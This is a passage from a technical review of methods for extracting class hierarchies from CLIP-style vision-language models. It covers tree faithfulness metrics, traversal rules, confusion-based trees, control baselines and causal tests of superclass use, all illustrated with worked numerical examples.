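The ViT-B/32 tree built from ten pictures per class did slightly better than the one built from phrases. These results reflect the quality of both the tree and the class vectors. One photograph of a dog represents dogs in general poorly, so even comparing images directly with its vector would often give the wrong class. A fair ratio would divide each tree's accuracy by the accuracy of direct comparison with the same picture vectors, but the researchers reported direct accuracy only for phrases.

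Schwalbe and colleagues report direct accuracy separately for each kind of class vector. They tested 13 vision-language models on four datasets, including CUB, the set of bird species. Averaged over models and kinds of class vector, the results in percent were:

| Dataset | Classes | Direct accuracy | Tree accuracy | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 86.6 | 82 | 94.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 63 | 35 | 55 |
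| CUB | 200 | 49 | 22 | 37 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 67.5 | 18 | 26 |

The averages hide a large difference between trees built from pictures and trees built from text. This table shows the faithfulness of each, in percent, along with trees built from the mean of the two vectors:

| Dataset | Pictures | Pictures and text | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.9 | 97.7 | 88.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.2 | 66.4 | 36.0 |
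| CUB | 56.2 | 31.1 | 25 |
| ImageNet | 38.4 | 34.2 | 5.6 |

On ImageNet, direct comparison with the text vectors classified 62.7% of the pictures correctly, while the tree built from the same vectors classified only 3.3% correctly. This is awkward because CLIP normally classifies with the text vectors, yet the tree built from them reproduces CLIP's answers worst.

The text result on CUB is weak evidence of how faithful the tree is to the classifier, because the classifier itself performs so poorly. Direct comparison with text classified only 4.4% of the birds correctly and the tree about 1%, while guessing would give 0.5%.

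### Why larger trees do worse

A single wrong decision is enough to put a picture in the wrong class, and larger trees can require more decisions. The average maximum depth was 6.3 on CIFAR-10, 20.7 on CIFAR-100, 25.0 on CUB and 51 on ImageNet. If each decision is right 97% of the time and errors are independent, 6 decisions will all be right 83% of the time, but 51 will all be right only 21% of the time. A balanced tree for ImageNet would need about 10 decisions, which would all be right 74% of the time.

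Running the same calculation backwards gives the success rate per decision that would produce each ratio over a path of maximum depth. This rate is about 98% for the picture trees on each of the three larger datasets, and about 95% for the text trees on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. These rates are rough, since most leaves lie above the maximum depth and the published depths combine both kinds of tree. Still, they suggest that the ratio is low on ImageNet because its trees have more decisions, which were not much worse than those in the CIFAR-100 trees. The low ratio is therefore weak evidence that the network's larger classes are less orderly on ImageNet.

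Schwalbe and colleagues expected most errors to occur near the leaves, where one kind of terrier might be mistaken for another. To test this, they defined soft accuracy as the fraction of steps along the correct path that come before the first error. In the five-class example, the path to *cat* has three steps. A picture of a cat scores 2/3 if it is classified as a dog, because only the last step is wrong, and 0 if it is classified as a vehicle, because the first step is wrong.

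Average soft accuracy was 89% on CIFAR-10, 59% on CIFAR-100, 36% on CUB and 39% on ImageNet. Over all the experiments, it was 10.9 points below direct accuracy, so the researchers rejected their explanation for the larger datasets. Their figures imply that the typical wrong turn was closer to the root than to the leaf. On ImageNet, 18% of the pictures followed the whole path, so the other 82% must have followed about a quarter of it on average for the mean to reach 39%. On CIFAR-100, the pictures that didn't follow the whole path followed a little over a third of it on average.

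In a lopsided tree, many early decisions may only separate a few unusual classes from everything else, so an early error doesn't necessarily mean that the tree classified an animal as a vehicle. The comparison with direct accuracy is also unfair, because only the tree's wrong answers can receive partial credit. Placing the direct answers in the same tree and scoring them the same way would make the comparison fair.

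### Stopping before the leaf

When the choice of the next node is too uncertain, traversal can stop at an inner node and return a superclass. Keser and colleagues proposed this for objects that fit none of the subclasses. Schwalbe and colleagues implemented it by giving each node a threshold based on the training pictures. Traversal stops if the picture is less similar to the best-matching child than about 99% of the training pictures were.

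Ideally, traversal would stop at the last node before the first wrong turn. If a picture of a dog ends up at *cat*, that node is the parent of *cat* and *dog*. The researchers counted the steps between this node and the prediction, then scaled the count to between 0 and 1, where lower is better.

| Dataset | Picture tree, to the leaf | With early stopping | Text tree, to the leaf | With early stopping |
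|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.060 | 0.069 | 0.090 | 0.086 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.198 | 0.190 | 0.176 | 0.131 |
| CUB | 0.199 | 0.170 | 0.049 | 0.014 |
| ImageNet | 0.227 | 0.178 | 0.104 | 0.035 |

Early stopping helped on the larger datasets. On CIFAR-10 it made the picture trees slightly worse, probably because most of their leaves were already correct and stopping early could only remove detail.

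This measure counts only the steps after a wrong turn, not how early the turn came. A picture sent from the root directly to a wrong leaf is only one step from the last correct node. The text trees therefore score well on CUB and ImageNet, although nearly all their answers are wrong.

In a second test, the researchers reported no significant effect from early stopping. They measured the distance between the predicted concept and the true one in SUMO, a general-purpose ontology written by people. On ImageNet, the average distance was 4.4 steps with early stopping and 4.0 without it. On CIFAR-100, it was 4.3 with early stopping and 4.2 without it. The superclass where traversal stopped was thus no closer in meaning to the right answer than the wrong leaf would have been.

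It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from stopping at the right node. When most leaves are wrong, stopping at random nodes would often end closer to the last correct node too, so random stopping would be a useful control. In deep trees, the threshold can also stop many pictures by mistake. If each node wrongly stops 1% of pictures, independently of the others, 51 nodes stop 40% of them. The real share is probably lower, because the same unusual pictures are likely to fall below several thresholds.

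### Equal accuracy with different answers

The faithfulness ratio divides the tree's accuracy by the network's, so it doesn't measure how often the two give the same answer. Suppose the network is right on 90 of 100 pictures and the tree on 88, which gives a ratio of 0.98. If both are right on the same 88 pictures and make the same mistake on another 10, they agree on 98. If the tree is instead right on all 10 pictures that the network gets wrong, and wrong on 12 that the network gets right, they agree on only 78.

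If A is the network's accuracy and T the tree's, the share of pictures on which they agree has these limits:

max(0, A + T − 1) ≤ agreement ≤ 1 − |A − T|.

With the longer phrase, Keser and colleagues' trees for ViT-L/14 and ResNet-50 both have a ratio of 0.97. The true agreement must lie between 87% and 97% for ViT-L/14 but could be anywhere from 36% to 98% for ResNet-50, so the same ratio is much less informative about the weaker model.

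A low ratio shows that a tree is unfaithful more reliably than a high ratio shows that it is faithful. On ImageNet, where the average accuracy is 67.5% for the network and 18% for the tree, the two can agree on at most about half of the pictures. The ratio can also rise above 1 if a tree corrects some of the network's mistakes, even though each correction is a disagreement.

Keser and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy is only a proxy and say that future experiments should compare the predictions directly. This would take little extra work, since both sets of predictions already exist, and it would not require labelled pictures. The pictures that the network gets wrong are especially useful, because a good tree and a good network will agree on most easy pictures just by being right. If both mistake the same deer for a horse, their agreement is harder to explain by accuracy alone.

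### What a random tree would score

A random tree might also reach high agreement, so high agreement does not show that the tree groups the classes well. Suppose that all the class vectors are at right angles to one another and a picture's embedding equals the vector of its class. At every node on the path to the right leaf, the child whose group includes the right class has a positive similarity to the picture, and the other child has a similarity of 0. Traversal then finds the right leaf in any tree, including one that pairs cats with trucks.

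The advantage shrinks as the groups grow. The picture's similarity to an equal average of k such classes is 1/√k, which is 0.45 for a group of 5 and 0.045 for a group of 500. Small disturbances in the picture's embedding can easily outweigh a similarity of 0.045. A random tree might therefore do quite well with ten classes and fail with a thousand.

It also does worse when the class vectors are close together. In the five-class example, a tree could pair cat with truck and dog with car, then join horse to the second pair. If each picture lies exactly on its class vector, the sensible tree classifies all five correctly, while this one gets only horse and truck right.

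A faithfulness ratio of 94% on CIFAR-10 is hard to interpret without a baseline. A researcher can get one by shuffling the class names among the leaves of the extracted tree, recomputing the parents, measuring the ratio again, and repeating this many times. The shuffled trees keep the shape of the original, so a difference in depth can't be mistaken for a difference in grouping. Schwalbe and colleagues used random trees to calibrate their edit distance, but not the faithfulness ratio.

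Some related comparisons involve training. With trained nodes, Wang and Paschke's random trees did almost as well on CIFAR-10 as their CLIP-based trees. Wan and colleagues trained their network to fit either its own tree or WordNet's. With its own tree, its accuracy was 94.82% on CIFAR-10 and 64.23% on the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet. With WordNet's, it was 94.37% and 60.26%. CIFAR-10's ten classes may be too few to tell a good tree from a mediocre one.

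### A wrong tree or a poor rule

When traversal gives the wrong answer, the cause may be the grouping or the rule for moving through it. *To Each Metric Its Decoding* (2025), a paper on classifiers that use a hierarchy, helps separate the two by treating the model as a source of probabilities for the leaves and the decision rule as a separate function that turns them into an answer. The answer may be an inner node even if the model gives probabilities only for leaves.

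Wan and colleagues ran two rules on the same tree. The hard rule follows the highest-scoring branch at each node and never goes back. The soft rule converts the scores at each node into probabilities, multiplies them along every path and picks the leaf with the highest product. Suppose a picture of a horse gets 0.52 for *vehicle* and 0.48 for *animal*. Within the animals, *horse* gets 0.95, and within the vehicles, *car* gets 0.60. The hard rule picks *vehicle* and then *car*. Under the soft rule, *car* gets 0.52 × 0.60 = 0.31 and *horse* gets 0.48 × 0.95 = 0.46, so the prediction is *horse*.

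The table gives the accuracy of both rules, in percent, for a network without any training to fit the tree.

| Dataset | Network itself | Hard rule | Soft rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.97 | 94.32 | 94.38 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.92 | 57.63 | 61.93 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64.13 | 39.57 | 45.51 |

On Tiny ImageNet, the soft rule raised the ratio of tree accuracy to network accuracy from 0.62 to 0.71 without changing the tree, so the hard rule caused part of the apparent unfaithfulness. Training the network to fit the tree raised the hard rule's accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 74.29%, but the tree then describes a different network.

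Scaling the parent vectors to length 1 can also send pictures down the wrong branch. A picture's cosine similarity to a parent of two classes is its average similarity to them divided by the length of their average vector, which is shorter when the classes are farther apart. Suppose a picture has a similarity of 0.28 to one class and 0.25 to each of two others, whose similarity to each other is 0.5. The average of those two has length 0.87, so the picture's similarity to their parent is 0.25 / 0.87 = 0.29. Traversal chooses the pair, although the single class is closer to the picture than either member. When the similarities are positive, the scaling thus favors broad groups, regardless of whether the grouping is right.

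At the other extreme, a rule can make any tree look perfectly faithful. If the network predicts a class in the usual way and we then read the path to that class from the tree, the tree will agree with the network on every picture. This would be true even if the tree's groups were random, because the tree isn't used to predict the class.

Other rules use the tree a little more. If the network gives 0.40 to *horse*, 0.35 to *car* and 0.25 to *truck*, its best single class is *horse*, but the two vehicles have 0.60 between them. Which answer is better depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. To find out whether the tree or the rule is at fault, a researcher can run several rules on both the extracted tree and shuffled trees. If the extracted tree does better under a rule that uses the groups, the grouping accounts for some of the improvement.

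### Blocks of mistakes

The network's mistakes provide evidence that does not depend on averaged parents or a traversal rule. In 2017, before CLIP existed, Alsallakh and colleagues studied such mistakes in ImageNet classifiers by ordering the classes in their confusion matrices so that similar classes were adjacent. Nearly all the mistakes fell within the two large blocks described earlier, natural objects and artifacts, and most of the mistakes in each block fell within smaller blocks inside it. Ordering the classes by WordNet's hierarchy revealed the same pattern.

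If the mistakes were spread at random, two blocks of equal size would contain about half of them, so a share of more than 98% is far above chance. Repeated mistakes outside the blocks often indicated problems in the data rather than odd groupings in the network.

The researchers also looked inside the networks for what the members of a group had in common, and found units that responded to whole groups, often because of shape, pose or background. Some units that responded to wheeled vehicles also responded strongly to mammals, apparently because of a shared pose. No unit they found clearly separated devices from other classes, so a category can make sense to people and belong to a block of mistakes without having a single unit that represents it.

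A group can also depend on a feature that has little to do with its meaning. When Alsallakh and colleagues converted the pictures to greyscale, the share of pictures classified as fruit that actually showed fruit fell by 60%. The network now confused food with things such as tableware, containers, fungi and fish. The original pattern of mistakes had depended partly on colour, so it described how the network behaved on colour photographs rather than a fixed hierarchy inside it.

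### Building a tree from the outputs

Kang and Lin derived a class hierarchy from a confusion matrix in 2021, and researchers in other fields have since used similar methods. *Deep Multimodal Wearable Sensor Fusion for Detection of Body-Focused Repetitive Behaviors* (2026) describes a simple version for a network that recognises gestures. If M(u, v) is the share of examples of class u that the network labels as v, the distance between the two classes is

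d(u, v) = 1 − ½ [M(u, v) + M(v, u)].

Two classes are close together if the network often confuses them, and average linkage builds a tree from these distances. Like any hierarchical clustering, this eventually joins all the classes, even those that the network never confuses. Averaging the two directions of confusion also hides cases in which the network mistakes one class for another but not the reverse.

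The method in *CHEAR* (2026), a paper on recognising human activities, addresses both problems. It keeps the two directions separate and compares each kind of mistake with the number to be expected from how often each class is misclassified and how often the model wrongly chooses each label. If A(i, j) is the probability that the model labels class i as the wrong class j, the excess is

B(i, j) = A(i, j) − k_out(i) k_in(j) / m,

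where k_out(i) is the sum of all the mistakes on class i, k_in(j) is the sum of all the mistakes that end in label j, and m is the total.

Suppose a classifier makes these mistakes, in percent of each true class:

| True class | labelled *cat* | labelled *dog* | labelled *car* | labelled *truck* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| dog | 10 | | 0 | 10 |
| car | 0 | 0 | | 10 |
| truck | 2 | 2 | 6 | |

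The classifier labels 10% of cats as *dog* and 10% as *truck*. Because it overuses *truck* for every class, the expected rate for cats labelled as *truck* is also 10%, so there is no excess. The expected rate for *dog* is only 4%, which leaves an excess of 6 points. The method merges two groups only if the total excess between them is positive. Here it merges cat with dog and car with truck, then stops because joining the two pairs would give a negative total. A class with no stable pattern of confusion stays on its own.

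Both methods only sort the classes into groups, so they don't show which class is more general. *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that does, using the probabilities a model gives to all its labels. It makes one class the child of another if the broader class tends to accompany the narrower one more than the reverse. The researchers used it to arrange wine aromas from the answers of Llama 405B, a large language model, to 1,260 short prompts. However, this method can only choose parents from the list of labels. It could put *cat* under *animal* if both were listed, but it could not discover *animal* from a list of only *cat*, *dog*, *car* and *truck*.

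### Confusion without a superclass

A block of mistakes can arise in a classifier that has no superclasses at all. Take the five class vectors from the earlier example and suppose that the pictures of each class scatter around its direction with a standard deviation of 10°. The classifier compares each picture with the five vectors and chooses the nearest, without computing any parent. If the scatter follows a normal distribution, its answers, in percent, are:

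| True class | *cat* | *dog* | *horse* | *car* | *truck* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 69.1 | 30.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| dog | 30.9 | 62.5 | 6.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| horse | 0.0 | 6.7 | 91.0 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| car | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 75.1 | 22.7 |
| truck | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 22.6 | 77.3 |

When each class has the same number of pictures, about 96% of the mistakes confuse one animal with another or one vehicle with another. This pattern comes entirely from the distances between the individual classes, although someone who saw only this table might conclude that the classifier first chooses a superclass and then a class within it.

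A tree built from the class vectors and a tree built from the mistakes are therefore not independent evidence. *HCL-FF* (2026), which builds its tree from a classifier's weights as Wan and colleagues do, explains that the two should resemble each other because classes whose weights point in similar directions are easier to confuse and also merge earlier. If the two trees match, the clustering has probably captured the distances that matter for the network's answers, but the match is not further evidence that the network represents *animal* separately from cats, dogs and horses.

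A stricter test would use the distance between two classes' vectors and the scatter of their pictures to predict how often the network should confuse them. The researcher would then check whether the network confuses classes in the same group more often than predicted. The null model in *CHEAR* allows for difficult classes and overused labels, but not for resemblance. The five-class example would show no excess, because resemblance accounts for every mistake. If a real network did show an excess, the researcher could at least rule out the distances between individual classes as the explanation.

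## Whether the hierarchy was learned in training

A hierarchy that separates animals from vehicles may reflect visual similarities in the photographs more than what the network learned. Many animals are furry and stand on grass, while many vehicles have straight edges and painted surfaces. To find out what training contributed, a researcher has to check whether the same hierarchy appears in an untrained network.

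*Look, Listen and Learn* (2017) describes an early check of whether groupings were learned, using a network trained to match video frames with sounds. In a plot of the trained network's representations, clips of the same action often clustered together, while a copy with random weights showed no clusters. However, weak groupings can be hard to see in a plot, and later work that counted individual comparisons found some in untrained image encoders.

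### Hierarchical angular separation

Nguyen and colleagues test how well a set of embeddings fits a given hierarchy. They call the property they look for hierarchical angular separation: a concept is closer to its descendants than to concepts outside its subtree. If h(u) is the embedding of a superclass u, the condition is

cos(h(u), h(v)) > cos(h(u), h(w))

for every descendant v of u and every outsider w, meaning a concept that is neither below u nor above it.

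The five-class example satisfies the condition. Nguyen and colleagues represent a superclass by the average of all the pictures below it, which puts *animal* at 26.5° and *vehicle* at 97.5°. The condition fails if a bird at 80° replaces the horse and a plane at 60° replaces the car, angles that might arise if both usually appear against the sky. *Animal* then moves to 35.6° and *vehicle* to 82.5°.

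| Case | Similarity of *animal* to its members | Similarity of *animal* to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | cat 0.96, dog 0.99, horse 0.92 | car 0.45, truck 0.20, *vehicle* 0.33 |
| Violated | cat 0.90, dog 0.96, bird 0.71 | plane 0.91, truck 0.35, *vehicle* 0.68 |

In the second case, *animal* is more similar to plane than to bird. One of the three outsiders breaks the condition, so the violation percentage for *animal* is 33%. On ImageNet, the researchers average this percentage over 375 superclasses.

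### What the photographs already contain

Raw pixels and an untrained image encoder had about half as many violations with WordNet's hierarchy as with a shuffled one, and a trained CLIP model had less than a tenth as many. Nguyen and colleagues also tested random vectors, which contain no information about the pictures, and found violation rates of 76.02% with WordNet's hierarchy and 76.33% with a shuffled one. The partial hierarchy in the untrained encoder therefore comes from the photographs, and the encoder's random weights leave it almost unchanged.

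The choice of network made little difference. Six untrained image encoders of different designs and sizes all scored between 27% and 30%. The pattern also held for the 200 bird species in the CUB dataset, arranged by a bird taxonomy. The untrained encoder's violation rate rose from 33.6% to 66.3% after shuffling, and the trained encoder's rose from 3.8% to 41.2%.

An untrained text encoder had far more violations than an untrained image encoder. Among text encoders, only the trained ones had few. This is expected, since nothing in the spelling of "cat" and "dog" shows that the animals are alike.

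Averaging can also create a hierarchy where there is none. If the same pictures go into the average for *dog* and the average for *labrador*, the two averages will be similar whatever the pictures show. When the researchers let superclasses and subclasses share examples, random vectors had only 1.19% violations, fewer than CLIP. They avoided the problem by computing each superclass from half the pictures and comparing it with concepts computed from the other half.

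Schwalbe and colleagues, among others, compute each parent in an extracted tree from its children, so a parent's closeness to its children is not evidence of a hierarchy. Even two unrelated classes, represented by vectors of equal length at right angles, each have a cosine similarity of 0.71 to their average.

### How text can inherit a hierarchy from images

To explain why text embeddings acquire the hierarchy only in training, Nguyen and colleagues use the simplified model mentioned earlier, in which the image embeddings stay fixed. Training can move each concept's text embedding anywhere but penalizes long vectors. Each caption names the picture's leaf class or a class above it, a pattern the researchers call hierarchical co-occurrence.

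For a simple linear training objective, they derive the best text embedding a(k) for a concept k exactly. It points in the direction of

m(k) − ξ(k) m,

where m(k) is the average of the images whose captions name k, m is the average of all images, and ξ(k) is a positive number that is larger for concepts that captions rarely name. Besides the pull towards the average dog picture, the formula for *dog* thus includes a shift away from the average of all pictures. The researchers suggest that this shift also helps to keep text and images in separate regions of the space.

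If the shift and the random variation between pictures are small, most of the image hierarchy carries over to the text. An outsider can violate the condition in the text embeddings only if it violated or nearly violated it in the image embeddings. By the theorem, the percentage of text violations at each superclass is, with high probability, at most the combined percentage of image violations and near-violations.

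A near-violation is an outsider that is less similar to the superclass than the least similar member, but only by a small margin τ. In the bird example, *vehicle* meets the condition by just 0.03. With τ = 0.1, the theorem would allow both plane and *vehicle* to violate the condition in the text embeddings, but not truck. In the example with horse, even car meets the condition by 0.47, so the theorem would allow no violations in the text embeddings.

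The theorem has demanding assumptions. The captions that name a superclass must cover its leaf classes equally, so that "dog" does not mostly accompany dalmatians, and each superclass's image vector must be the exact average of its leaves' vectors. The margin τ is eight times the largest combined disturbance from the shift and random variation, divided by the length of the shortest concept vector. A margin of 0.1 therefore allows a disturbance of only 1.25% of that length. The researchers prove a similar result for the kind of objective that CLIP uses, but only when the penalty on long vectors is strong enough.

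Real data do not meet these conditions. For ImageNet pictures and three image encoders, the required margin exceeded 2, the largest possible difference between two cosines, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. The researchers therefore computed the best text embeddings directly from the formula, then repeated the calculation after shuffling the superclass captions among the pictures. The table gives the violation percentages.

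| Image encoder | Images | Text, correct captions | Text, shuffled captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 25.55 | 27.11 | 61.63 |
| OpenAI's CLIP | 2.95 | 9.58 | 54.06 |
| OpenCLIP | 2.42 | 8.35 | 54.17 |

Most of the hierarchy carried over even though the theorem did not apply. The theorem allows for the worst case, in which each vector moves in its own harmful direction. In this calculation, all the text embeddings shifted along the same line, which cancelled much of the effect. But the text embeddings had more violations than the trained encoders' images did, so the transfer also introduced errors.

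The row for the untrained encoder is the most relevant to where the hierarchy came from. Its text embeddings fitted the hierarchy almost as well as its images did. A text hierarchy can therefore form during training and still come from similarities between the photographs.

Captions also contribute to the grouping. If all the class vectors were at right angles and people used one word for both cats and trucks, the model would place that word near both. The hierarchy in the text embeddings would then reflect how people use words, even if the pictures looked nothing alike.

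Simulations with an objective like CLIP's gave similar results. They used an artificial hierarchy with five levels below the root and three branches at each node. Text violations fell to zero with correct captions, at a much weaker penalty than the theorem requires, but stayed near 60% with shuffled captions.

In the most realistic experiment, Nguyen and colleagues trained both encoders of a small CLIP model from scratch on ImageNet. Captions that named either the leaf class or one above it produced the fewest text violations. Violations fell less when captions named only the leaf class, and remained high when superclass names were shuffled among the pictures. In the simplified model, all concepts that no caption mentions end up with the same text embedding. This may help explain why rare words such as "avifaunal" are unreliable names for groups, although a real text encoder can also use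 parts of words.

The theorem holds the image embeddings fixed, so it cannot explain why training reduced their violations from about 28% to 3%, or why photographs fit WordNet's hierarchy.

### Superclasses come before classes

Alsallakh and colleagues observed that groups of classes separate early in training, after only a few epochs (passes through the training pictures). *Hypernym Bias* (Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin, 2025) later measured this in four image classifiers that started from random weights and learned the 1,000 flat labels of ImageNet. A hypernym is a word for a broader class, such as "animal" for "cat".

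Superclass predictions were scored by replacing each predicted class with the larger class above it in WordNet. The main test used three groups, with 522 classes of artifacts, 398 of animals and 80 of other things. A network that mistook a spaniel for a terrier was still scored as correct on the superclass, because both are animals.

With only three groups, a network will often get the superclass right by luck. As a control, the researchers made three random superclasses of the same sizes. A network that picks the wrong class still has a probability of

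0.522² + 0.398² + 0.080² = 0.44

of landing in the right random group. If p is its accuracy on single classes, its expected accuracy on the random groups is p + 0.44(1 − p). ResNet-50, which finished with 79% on single classes, should therefore reach about 88% on the random groups, and it reached 87.6%. On the WordNet groups it reached 97.7%.

To compare speed, the researchers counted the epochs needed to reach 95% of the best accuracy on each grouping. ResNet-50 needed 6 epochs for the WordNet superclasses and 64 for the random ones. Smaller groups took longer to learn, but the network still learned WordNet's faster. When the researchers divided the animals into 18 groups, it needed 48 epochs for the WordNet groups and 114 for the random ones.

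The WordNet groups' lead over random groups was larger in ResNet-50 than in the smaller ResNet-18 because ResNet-50 took longer on the random groups. With 72 superclasses, both networks needed 31 epochs for the WordNet groups. For random groups, ResNet-18 needed 88 epochs and ResNet-50 needed 114, since the larger network kept improving at single classes for longer. ResNet-50 also ended with fewer superclass errors (2.3% against 3.7%), so superclasses are not simple enough for a small network to learn perfectly.

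Malashin and colleagues attribute the early lead to features that many classes share. Fur, for example, appears in pictures of many animals, so training strengthens fur detectors more often than detectors for one breed's markings. They found no support for two other explanations: that a network's early layers are enough to recognise superclasses, and that superclasses depend more on coarse image content that survives blurring. The early lead also appeared on CIFAR-100, though less strongly. It appeared in a text classifier too, but that classifier had already learned from text before the experiment.

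The comparison with random groups rules out group size as the cause, but not visual resemblance. The classes that WordNet groups as animals look more alike than randomly chosen classes do, and part of that resemblance is present in the raw pixels. A stricter control would use groups of classes that look alike but are unrelated in meaning, which a researcher could find by clustering images by their pixel values.

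Like the blocks of mistakes, this pattern can arise in a classifier that represents no superclass. In the five-class example, suppose the pictures of each class scatter with a standard deviation of 30° early in training and 10° later. As a control, put cat, horse and truck in one random group and dog and car in another. The accuracies are then:

| Grouping | Scatter of 30° | Scatter of 10° | Early accuracy as a share of later accuracy |
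|---|---|---|---|
| Single classes | 44% | 75% | 59% |
| Animals and vehicles | 86% | 99% | 87% |
| Random groups | 55% | 75% | 73% |

Accuracy on the animal and vehicle superclasses approaches its later level sooner than accuracy on the random groups, simply because the classes within each superclass are close together. This early lead is therefore good evidence of which distinctions become reliable first, but weak evidence that the network represents *animal* separately.

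Later training can make the hierarchy less visible. Malashin and colleagues compared the distances between classes in ResNet-50 with the number of steps between them in WordNet. The correlation rose rapidly in the first five epochs, reached about 0.6 in the middle of training and then declined.

They connect the decline with neural collapse, a state that classifiers approach when they get nearly every training picture right. The pictures of each class shrink towards one point, and the points for different classes move towards being equally far apart. If the distances became exactly equal, small errors would determine the shape of an extracted tree. In their own experiment on neural collapse, the class averages still showed some hierarchy in the final epoch. This work concerns classifiers with a fixed list of labels, so it may not apply to CLIP.

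### Controls for an extracted tree

Anyone who wants to claim that a network learned its tree should compare it with at least three others, all built with the same distance and linkage:

- **An untrained copy of the network.** The copy has the same design and embeds the same pictures or phrases, but its weights are random. Several random starts show how much the tree varies by chance.
- **Raw pixels.** Clustering the average picture of each class shows which groups need no network at all.
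- **Shuffled labels.** The shuffled trees suggested earlier as a baseline for faithfulness also show how well a meaningless grouping would score against WordNet.

Trees built from text can't be compared with trees built from pixels, but comparing them with trees from an untrained text encoder is still useful. The WordNet phrases that Schwalbe and colleagues used include definitions, and many definitions of animals share words, so an untrained encoder might group those classes just because their phrases overlap.

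The comparison should cover the groups themselves as well as the overall scores. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) looked for dimensions of object representation that many networks share, and used untrained networks, pixels and noise as controls. The untrained networks shared some structure with one another, but it differed strongly from what the trained networks had learned. Similarly, two trees could fit WordNet about equally well but have few groups in common.

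A group that appears only in the trained network's tree is good evidence of learning if it recurs across several training runs. A group that also appears in the untrained network's tree is harder to interpret, because comparing the two trees doesn't show whether the trained network learned it. For example, the untrained network might put ship and airplane together because pictures of both are mostly blue, while the trained network does so because it has learned the shapes of vehicles.

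Nguyen and colleagues made all three comparisons on the image side, but they tested WordNet's hierarchy instead of extracting a new one. Keser and colleagues extracted trees from three trained CLIP models, and Schwalbe and colleagues extracted them from 13 trained vision-language models. Neither group appears to have done the same with untrained copies. Wang and Paschke built trees from random vectors, which shows how well a meaningless tree can classify but not what the photographs contribute. The published trees are therefore evidence that an observer can read a hierarchy from these models, but they do not show how much of it the models learned.

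### Inherited groups can still affect the answers

A network may rely on a grouping that was already present in its data. Training does not push the network to discard a resemblance between images if it helps to separate the classes. For example, colour is in the pixels before training, and the classifier that Alsallakh and colleagues tested relied on it to recognise fruit. In the simplified model of CLIP, the text embeddings acquire the hierarchy of the images, and zero-shot classification compares every image with those embeddings.

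A network can learn a grouping that has no effect on a particular task. For example, training might place cats near dogs, but this may not affect the network's answers if the user only asks whether a picture shows a cat or a truck. Comparing trained and untrained networks can therefore show whether a hierarchy came from training, but not whether the network's answers depend on it.

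## Changing the representation to test whether superclasses are used

In zero-shot classification, a part of the picture's embedding that adds the same amount to every class's score doesn't affect which class is chosen, even if an observer can easily read the superclass from it. Suppose one coordinate is 1 for every animal picture and −1 for every vehicle picture, but 0 in every text vector. An observer could use this coordinate alone to separate the animals from the vehicles perfectly, but erasing it wouldn't change the ranking of the classes because it adds 0 to every score.

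*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studies a network trained on sequences of brackets. To close brackets in the right order, the network needs to know which open bracket came last. The researchers could read this from its internal state, as well as how deeply the brackets were nested and how far apart they were in the nesting structure. Performance hardly changed when they erased the parts of the state that showed depth and distance, but it collapsed when they blocked the network's attention to the last open bracket.

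### Removing or swapping what a superclass shares

To run such a test on a superclass, a researcher needs an estimate of what its members have in common. A simple estimate is the difference between the average vector of the animals and the average vector of the vehicles. If u is that difference rescaled to length 1, the embedding x without the shared component is

x′ = x − (x · u) u.

If the network relies on the superclass, this change should make it confuse animals with vehicles more often, but it should tell cats from dogs about as well as before.

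In a simple example, four classes have the vectors cat (2, 1, 0), dog (2, −1, 0), car (−2, 0, 1) and truck (−2, 0, −1). The animals average (2, 0, 0) and the vehicles average (−2, 0, 0), so the first coordinate separates the two superclasses. The second separates cat from dog, and the third separates car from truck. A picture's score for a class is the dot product of the picture's vector and the class's vector. The table gives the scores of a cat picture with the vector (2, 1, 0), before and after three different changes.

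| Change to the cat picture | cat | dog | car | truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3 | −4 | −4 |
| First coordinate removed | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| First coordinate swapped from 2 to −2 | −3 | −5 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 subtracted from the second coordinate | 3 | 5 | −4 | −4 |

After the removal, cat still has the highest score, so accuracy on this picture doesn't change. The effect shows only in the full ranking, where dog drops from second place to last, below both vehicles. Cat's lead over the vehicles shrinks from 9 points to 1, while its lead over dog stays at 2. The swap is a stronger test because it produces a particular kind of mistake, in which the network classifies the cat picture as a vehicle. Car and truck tie because nothing in a cat picture favours either.

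The last row is a control that moves the picture's embedding exactly as far as removing the superclass does. It changes the prediction from cat to dog, so by accuracy alone the control seems to do more damage than the removal. A real control would subtract many random vectors of that length and average the results. Removing the embedding's component along a random direction would be too weak, because random directions are nearly perpendicular to the embedding and removing one would barely move it.

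The type of mistake also matters when we test many pictures. Suppose that the pictures of each class scatter around the class vector with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every coordinate. The classifier then labels 97.7% of cat pictures correctly and nearly all the others as dogs. After we remove the first coordinate, it labels 84.9% correctly, 14.5% as vehicles and only 0.6% as dogs. The change from confusing cats with dogs to confusing them with vehicles suggests that the classifier was using the superclass. The 13-point fall in accuracy is weaker evidence because it could have many causes.

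Part of this result follows from arithmetic alone, since even a meaningless grouping shows a weak version of the pattern. Suppose the researcher groups cat with truck and dog with car, then removes from the cat picture's representation whatever separates the two groups. Cat's lead over dog falls from 2 to 1 and its lead over car from 9 to 8, but its lead over truck stays at 9. The researcher therefore has to compare the size of the effect with its size for many shuffled groups.

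Testing the component on classes that weren't used to estimate it also helps. For example, researchers can estimate it from cats, dogs, cars and trucks, then test it on horses and buses. Changing an earlier layer is more informative than changing the final embedding, because the rest of the network still has to process the altered state. In CLIP, researchers can calculate the effect of changing the final embedding from the vectors, without running an experiment.

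### Edits to vision-language models

No published experiment appears to have removed or swapped a superclass in a vision-language model and measured the mistakes in this way. The closest experiments edit other concepts.

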